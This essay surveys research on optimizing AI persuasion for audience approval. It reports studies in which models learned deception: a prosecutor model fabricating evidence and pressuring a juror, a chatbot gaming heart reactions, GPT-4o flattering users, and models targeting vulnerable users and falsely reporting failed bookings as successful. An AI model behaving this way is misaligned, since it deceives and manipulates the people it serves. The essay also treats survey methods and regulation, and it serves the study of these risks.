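Some of the invented details were small. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. Populist rhetoric also became more common in campaign statements. For example, it appeared in 29.9% of Qwen's statements, up from 26.7%.

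The study's headline percentages make these changes sound larger than they are. The "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise on social media, about three more misleading posts in every hundred. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's, about three more pitches among 1,024. Inconsistency in GPT-4o's ratings could explain the marketing rise, since its three checks of the untrained model gave rates of 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5%. The rises in election disinformation are more convincing because they appeared in both models after both kinds of training.

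In one case, training reduced Llama's disinformation on social media by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populism rose again, but on average election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harm therefore depends partly on the audience the model is trained to please.

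"Engagement" in this study also has a narrower meaning than usual. None of the invented users liked, shared or commented on anything. They had to choose between two posts, and the "7.5% engagement boost" means that they chose the trained model's post 57.5% of the time. Because the test doesn't allow rejecting both options, a voter who would have deleted both campaign statements still gives one of them a win. A model can therefore keep winning while both statements get worse, and the test cannot show when the campaign would have done better to send nothing.

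El and Zou checked one result with real people by asking them which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same rate as the simulated audience. This is good evidence for sales pitches, where people were no better able than the simulated audience to check whether the case was silicone. The test didn't cover campaign statements or social media posts, and El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalize made-up claims.

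### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded a model for changing what its listener said it believed. They used 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn the juror stated the probability that it would convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

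juror's final probability − juror's starting probability

Because the evidence list is fixed, any factual claim that it doesn't support counts as a fabrication. In one case, a man stood trial for killing Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804, when rumours of a ghost had frightened the neighbourhood. The prosecutor claimed, without support from the evidence, that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night.

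The table shows the effect of 100 training steps with a stubborn juror, who started at a probability of 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in juror's probability, smaller prosecutor | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in juror's probability, larger prosecutor | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per case | about 1 | more than 6 |

By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor fabricated in nearly every case against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of cases against a juror whose belief started at 0.5. Both prosecutors also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues had them sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. Nobody had told them to invent anything. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward was the same for honest and dishonest methods.

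Not all of the fabrications were deliberate. Wei and colleagues later showed the models some of their own invented claims and asked whether each was true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted them, and it made more mistakes when it answered as a prosecutor. A campaign that relied on its model to check messages might therefore get fewer warnings as training went on.

Wei and colleagues tried several safeguards. Before training began, listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt cut their use by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training the models on clean examples first usually helped more. But most of the benefit disappeared once the models were rewarded only for the juror's belief. Some models listed the prohibited tactics in their reasoning and then used them anyway. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at that task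 but barely changed how they argued.

Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked much better, cutting the number of such tactics by more than half, though it reduced coercion more than distortion. The models also became less persuasive than those trained on belief alone. The best compromise combined the penalty, the list of tactics and clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. A campaign would find this harder to copy, because the penalty depends on a second model that can compare each claim with a short list of evidence, and no such list exists for a claim about what a new tax will do to rents.

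### Does the juror believe it?

The training also increased what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion, such as "I urge you to update your belief". This is a request for a higher number that gives the juror no reason to convict. If the juror's number goes up, the reward rises as much as it would for a good argument.

A juror's stated belief looks a lot like compliance, though this is an inference. The prosecutor asks for a number and can see the juror's reply. Kelman's students who heard the powerful speaker changed their answers only when he could read them, and a system rewarded for those answers would have learned that power persuades. It is unclear whether a language model can have a private view that differs from its stated one, but an experimenter could give a fresh copy of the juror the evidence and arguments without the demands, and see whether it gives the same number.

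In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader using hidden answers from a simulated listener. After each of the listener's replies, their software copies the conversation and asks the listener in the copy three yes-or-no questions, including whether it is more open to the proposal than before. The software then discards the copy, so the persuader never sees the answers. The listener can remain undecided or end the conversation without a decision, and its instructions make it more resistant under pressure. A persuader trained with these answers won full agreement in 52.5% of test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best one trained without them.

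This audience is more realistic than one that must choose between two messages. But the hidden answers come from the same model as the visible ones, so they can't show what a person in that situation would think. A "yes" to any of the three questions favours the persuader, and none asks whether the listener felt pressured.

Developers could avoid the problem by training on attitude changes measured in people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did this with an old 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it to prefer, from each pair of arguments for the same claim, the one whose reader had moved further towards that claim. They then had 835 Americans read political texts from several models. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments had increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an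 earlier version. The extra training on pairs added 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. One reader's change of rating may be a poor measure of how persuasive an argument is. If so, the measurement errors were large but unrelated to the arguments' actual persuasiveness, and selecting arguments by these ratings does little good or harm.

### Hearts and thumbs

Companies can also train models on the approval of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta, using the heart reactions that users can give to its chatbot's replies. Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and counted every reply without one as a negative example. A useful reply therefore counted the same as a useless one if the user closed the app without giving it a heart.

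Hearts at first looked like a sensible proxy. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts, and scores for hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together. The team then trained two new versions, giving hearts a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other, and tested them on real users.

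| | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" (0.72% before) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the larger weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed nonsense. The larger weight produced roughly 28 more hearts and 2,080 more replies containing "bye" per 100,000 replies.

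The reward model still predicted hearts correctly after training, but the connection between hearts and helpful replies weakened. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from another reward model trained on expert ratings. Han and colleagues recognised the problem and recommended using the heart score only alongside other checks.

OpenAI missed a similar problem until after release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

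A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, the ratings may not have been the only cause of the flattery.

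Before OpenAI released the ChatGPT update, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The trial could not have corrected the training, because both relied on users' approval. ChatGPT's purpose is not persuasion, but a campaign would make the same mistake if it trained a model to write texts that get friendly replies and then judged the training by counting friendly replies.

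An average can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapist chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language revealed no change. If a campaign's model treated 2% of voters this way, 20,000 people on a list of a million would get manipulative messages. A staff member who read 20 conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of them.

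Safeguards sometimes replaced one harmful behavior with another. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, the booking failed, and the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

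Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Their results therefore show what training can do if such people exist, but not how common they are. Real systems also have limits that these experiments lacked. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in a single round on past ads, and an advertiser had to select each text before it ran. They suggest repeated rounds as a next step, and propose the same method for public campaigns on vaccination and energy use. Clicks would be an even poorer guide there than in advertising, because people can't get vaccinated by clicking on a post.

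### Can a language model stand in for the public?

Simulated audiences are popular because they answer in seconds and cost very little. Whether they are good enough depends on the task.

Language models have done well at forecasting the results of experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites the best-known success, a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues that *Nature* published in 2026. El and Zou summarise the study's 2024 preprint, in which GPT-4 forecast 476 effects from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, and GPT-4 did about as well as human forecasters.

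A correlation that high is useful to a researcher deciding which of several very different ideas to test, but it may be less useful to a campaign choosing among ten similar drafts. Forecasts that are typically wrong by 2 points will rank most of the ideas correctly if their effects range from 0 to 20 points, but they will rank the drafts almost at random if all ten have effects between 3 and 4 points.

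Simulated people are also too alike. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT play Americans with different backgrounds and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large US election survey, but the individual answers varied less than real people's. Complaints and unsubscribes come from people with extreme reactions. Suppose a text gets an average rating of 55 out of 100, and anyone who would rate it below 10 blocks the sender. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, about 36 people in 1,000 will block the sender. If simulated ratings have the same average but a standard deviation of 10, a campaign that relies on them will expect about three in a million.

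G. Elliott Morris and Verasight (2025) gave language models the traits of real survey respondents and asked how those people would answer. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the public's approval of Donald Trump and its voting intentions for Congress by 4 to 23 percentage points. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and newer models may do better. But the title of a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, listed in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), similarly describes simulated responses as "weak proxies" for people's economic preferences across 74 countries.

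A simulated audience can still be useful if it misestimates the level of opinion, because a sender mainly needs to know which message works better. If letter A gets 58% of people vaccinated and letter B gets 62%, the simulation mainly needs to rank B above A.

| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 58% | 62% | B |
| First simulation | 20% | 25% | B |
| Second simulation | 61% | 60% | A |

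The first simulation picks the right letter despite being off by almost 40 points, while the second is never off by more than 3 points but picks the wrong letter.

Recent work suggests that simulated audiences can match people's overall behavior without accurately predicting what will change it. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones in vaccination trials. Without extra training on trial data, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically. Training on data from a pilot study brought the predicted rates close to the real ones. But the predicted effects reproduced the differences between groups in the pilot, including those due to chance, and were no more accurate than forecasts made without a language model. The title of another paper, *Statistical realism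 is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), makes the same point. A company that advertises how closely its simulated public matches the census or last month's polls has not shown that it can predict which of two letters will be more persuasive.

Training a model on a simulated audience's reactions is riskier than using that audience for forecasts. Forecasts cover whatever messages people happen to write, and the errors may partly cancel out. Training steers the model toward messages that the audience overrates. El and Zou raise the possibility that simulated readers overrate text simply because it resembles their own style. If GPT-4o-mini rates a certain kind of phrase higher than people do, a model trained on its ratings will use that phrase more and more, and its score will keep rising. An earlier test on ordinary messages would not reveal the problem, because few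 of those messages would contain the phrase.

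## Measuring what an audience does not say

To learn whether its texts work, a campaign has to hear from real people who would never have replied to them. It can do this in several ways, but all take more effort than counting replies, and none corrects every error.

### Why a one-point effect takes 78,000 interviews

Suppose a campaign has a list of 500,000 voters and texts all but a random 50,000, the holdout group. In October, a polling firm asks a random sample of each group whom they support, without mentioning the campaign. A text that only stops opponents from replying will no longer look like a success, because the firm also questions people who did not reply.

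The pollster should be independent of the campaign. If the campaign made the calls itself, voters who were sick of its texts might hang up, and the survey would miss the same people the replies missed.

Small effects are expensive to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the pollster needs

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

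where p is the share of supporters and d is the difference between the groups. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The table assumes that support is near 50%.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

At $5 per interview, the one-point test would cost almost $400,000, which helps explain why campaigns count replies instead. If one voter in 50 agreed to answer, the firm would have to contact nearly four million people, about eight times the number on the list.

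Campaigns can make these tests cheaper. The pollster can question the same people before and after the campaign. If their two sets of answers on a support scale have a correlation of 0.9, the test needs only about a fifth as many people. For turnout, public records can replace the survey. A campaign can also test its whole programme of texts against no texts, instead of testing each draft separately. A campaign that can't afford to detect a one-point gain can still find out whether its texts are losing it five points.

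A holdout group also has a drawback if the messages work. When the effect is one percentage point, leaving out 50,000 voters loses the candidate about 500 votes. When the message is a vaccine reminder, some people in the holdout group may fall ill because they didn't receive it.

### Hiding each person's answer

Frightened people may lie to an independent pollster too. A list experiment lets them answer honestly without revealing their own view. To measure support for a curfew, for example, researchers could show half of the participants four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half would see the same statements plus "I support the curfew".

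If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second, whose list adds the statement about the curfew, agrees with 2.75, then about 65% support the curfew. When researchers ask directly, 80% say they do, which suggests that about 15% are pretending. Answering "three" doesn't reveal someone's view of the curfew, but anyone who answers "five" has agreed with every statement, including that one. Researchers therefore avoid lists on which many people would agree with everything.

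This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points. A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2.5 points, and a list experiment would need roughly 12,000 people per group to match it.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). People who saw a list of three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average. Those who saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added supported 1.92, which implies that 81% supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did. The researchers concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

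The same team repeated the experiments between 2020 and 2022, when Russia had become more repressive. Their follow-up, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, reports much larger gaps.

| Support for Putin | Direct question | List experiments |
|---|---|---|
| January and March 2015 | 86–88% | 79–81% |
| November 2020 | 63% | 50–54% |
| February and March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% |
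| June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |

These figures may exaggerate how many Russians were pretending to support Putin, because the list experiment probably produced estimates that were too low. The researchers also ran placebo experiments, which asked about leaders whom Russians had little reason to praise falsely. In 2021, 56% said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, while the list experiment put his support at 34%. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the figures were 61% and 39%. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount the items on a longer list.

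Frye and colleagues now think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but say they cannot be sure. That is a reasonable reading, though we can't infer the size of the undercount for Putin from the 22-point undercount for Castro. They write that without the placebo lists, they might have made strong and mistaken claims about how many Russians were hiding their views.

List experiments may be better at measuring change. Between June 2021 and June 2022, support for Putin rose by 15 points both on the direct question and in the experiment that listed historical leaders. If the undercount stayed the same, it cancels out. It would also cancel out in a comparison between people who received a message and a holdout group. But that comparison needs four groups, and detecting a one-point effect would take about 314,000 people in each. This makes list experiments impractical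 for a campaign choosing between two texts, though a government could use them to discover that fear is distorting its polls.

### Following up the people who stayed silent

A sender can learn a lot from a few dozen well-chosen interviews. One message that mocked opponents of a policy drew 38 favourable comments, 12 hostile ones and no response from 950 people. Judging by the comments alone, support looked like about 75%, when it was actually 38%.

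Suppose the sender picks 100 of the silent people at random and has an outside firm phone them, write to them and offer a small payment. Sixty answer, and 22 of those favour the policy. Support among the silent is then 22% if the other 40 are all opposed and 62% if they are all in favour. Including the comments puts overall support between 25% and 63%, compared with worst-case bounds of 4% and 99% from the comments alone. Sampling error could widen this range by up to about nine points at each end, but 75% would still be clearly too high.

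It matters that the firm chooses people at random and keeps trying to reach them. If it phoned all 950 once and stopped after 60 answers, it would mostly hear from people who are easy to reach. But some people were silent because they were tired of being asked, and more calls can tire them further.

### Counting complaints and departures

Opt-outs are easier to study because the software records every one. A sender needs about 23,000 people per group to detect a rise in the opt-out rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, but doesn't have to interview any of them. The Danish charity's reminder led about eight people to unsubscribe for each extra donor, which is why a sender should check the opt-out rate before calling a message a success.

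Opt-out counts miss people who are annoyed but stay on the list. The number of complaints can overstate how offensive the audience found a message, because a hundred organised opponents can make an accurate message look offensive by reporting it.

Treating such counts as hard limits, as Agrawal advises, has another advantage over adding them to the reward. Software rewarded for a low opt-out rate may favour messages with a hard-to-find unsubscribe link. A fixed limit weakens this incentive, although the software could still learn to stay just under the limit.

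### When early results reverse

Some harm takes months to appear. The people who know most about this problem work at large online platforms, which run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

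Participants agreed that effects seldom change direction. In one analysis at Netflix, for example, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data in 95% of tests. But reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of what people saw.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
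| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality checks for a random group | Activity rose by most measures after a month | Activity was lower after two years |

A persuasion system that sends more irritating messages is making this kind of change, so the reassuring average from Netflix may not apply to it. The published record is also skewed in two directions. Researchers prefer to write about surprising reversals, which makes reversals seem common. But companies usually stop tests that start badly, so they never find out which would have recovered.

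A long-run holdout group would catch slow harm, but engineers have to maintain it, and some users go without any real improvement for a year or more. The company also keeps changing its product during the test, so it is hard to tell which change affected the final result. For a campaign, the election will be over before the results are available.

### Predicting later results from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shorten the wait for later results. The method combines an experiment that has only early results with older records that show how early results relate to later ones.

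Suppose a charity's records show that donors who respond to an email give $60 more over the next two years than those who don't, and that people who unsubscribe give $30 less than those who stay. In an experiment, a new email raises the share who give by 1 percentage point and the share who unsubscribe by 3 points. The predicted change in later giving is

0.01 × $60 − 0.03 × $30 = −$0.30 per person

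The email looks like a success this week, but the charity should expect to lose money on it.

The prediction is sound only under three conditions. The charity must choose at random who gets the email, or adjust for differences between those who get it and those who don't. The email must affect later giving only through the early results that the charity measures. If it also irritates people who stay on the list but give less next year, the prediction will be too high. And the early results must predict later giving in the same way now as they did in the old records.

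Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. Estimates based on the first six quarters of data were close to the real effect over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from such an index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

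Old records can mislead even before anyone optimizes the index. People with more free time may both click more and stay longer, so clicks can predict loyalty without causing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a company can then raise short-term engagement while losing users in the long run.

Optimization makes this worse. One workshop participant described a platform on which activity at seven days predicts activity at 60 days. A team could raise seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but this might not raise activity at 60 days. In the charity example, software set to maximize the index could hide the unsubscribe link. If that cut unsubscribes by 3 points, the index would rise by $0.90 per person even though nobody had become more willing to give.

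Sigerson and colleagues advise companies to run at least a few long experiments to check their predictors, and to use each predictor only for the kind of change they tested it on. Replacing human-written texts with an AI agent is probably too large a change for a campaign to keep relying on its old predictor.

### Does better measurement help manipulators?

A sender who reads people accurately can also manipulate them more effectively. A campaign that only counts replies may waste money on texts that annoy everyone, but if it knew each voter's private fears, it could exploit those fears. With better information about individuals, a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained could more easily find the few users who reward bad advice. A dictator who learned how many citizens secretly opposed him might use that knowledge to decide when to send in the police.

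But bad measurement does not reliably protect the public. The message mocking opponents intimidated people because the software misread their silence. Still, the objection shows that accuracy isn't enough. It also matters who holds the data and what they want to achieve.

One safeguard is to have an outside organisation collect the answers and give the campaign only averages. The campaign would learn that a text gained it a point, but not which voters to press harder. In a list experiment, even the pollster can't usually tell what a particular person thinks. But a campaign could still use the averages to choose a false message over an honest one.

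Consent is another safeguard, but requiring it can bias the results, because people who agree to let a campaign study them are likely to be friendlier to it than people who refuse. A sender who relies on them is again hearing only from volunteers. A partial solution is to invite a random sample, respect every refusal, and report the refusals as missing answers.

There must also be limits on the goal, because accurate turnout data will help a campaign that wants its opponents to stay at home on election day. A better survey also won't stop a system from lying when lies persuade, so its methods need limits too, such as the penalty for deceptive tactics that Wei and colleagues added to training.

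### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates persuasion systems mainly by purpose. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its makers intend it to influence elections or how people vote, and people are directly exposed to its output. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the intention is enough, without proof that the system works. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027.

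In its published examples, the European Commission classifies a chatbot that talks to voters to win support for a candidate as high-risk, along with software that optimizes the targeting of political ads. It does not classify as high-risk a tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and send, or software that an opinion-research agency uses only to inform people.

Software that measures voters' moods for campaign staff might escape the high-risk rules because voters never see its output. EPD wants the Commission to include voter-analysis tools when their results feed directly into messages to voters. That would be sensible, since a wrong reading can affect every message that follows.

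Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating how these systems measure success. It requires makers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the systems are and by which metrics, and to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs distort what it learns next. But it does not define accuracy for systems meant to persuade, so a vendor could presumably report how well its software predicts replies without showing that replies indicate support.

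Other parts of the Act limit methods. According to BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act*, Article 5 bans harmful manipulation, including subliminal techniques. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. These include telling people they are talking to an AI system.

The EU's political advertising regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Under the text on EUR-Lex, advertisers can use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected it from the person and have that person's explicit consent. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political beliefs. Those who target ads must also disclose their targeting goals and any use of AI, and publish the results of a yearly assessment of risks to fundamental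 rights. Journalists and approved researchers can request this information for free.

The regulation requires publishers to include the number of views and engagements, where feasible, in the notice attached to a political ad. These numbers help the public see how far an ad has spread, but a reader could easily mistake a large number for a sign of popularity. The regulation also requires a way to report ads that break its rules, but not a count of people who found an ad upsetting or asked to stop receiving messages. It doesn't require anyone to compare people who saw an ad with a holdout group.

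### What AI companies allow

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans the use of its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A vendor that used OpenAI's models to text a million voters on a candidate's behalf would break this rule. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says the company also refuses political ads on its platform. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while its election statement seems to leave room for smaller uses.

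OpenAI no longer includes persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change. Banning customers from mass campaigning doesn't replace testing how persuasive a model is.

Anthropic once banned all campaign content, then narrowed the ban in a policy update to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or involve targeting voters. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests to create campaign content. Two of its models at the time, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of the requests. In longer conversations that simulated covert influence operations, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time.

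These tests measure whether a model refuses bad requests. They do not examine how a customer judges the messages that the model agrees to write. A campaign could ask for ten honest texts, as the rules allow, and then choose the one with the friendliest replies, which are friendly because the text drove opponents away. If the campaign ran an open model on its own computers, neither company's policy would apply.
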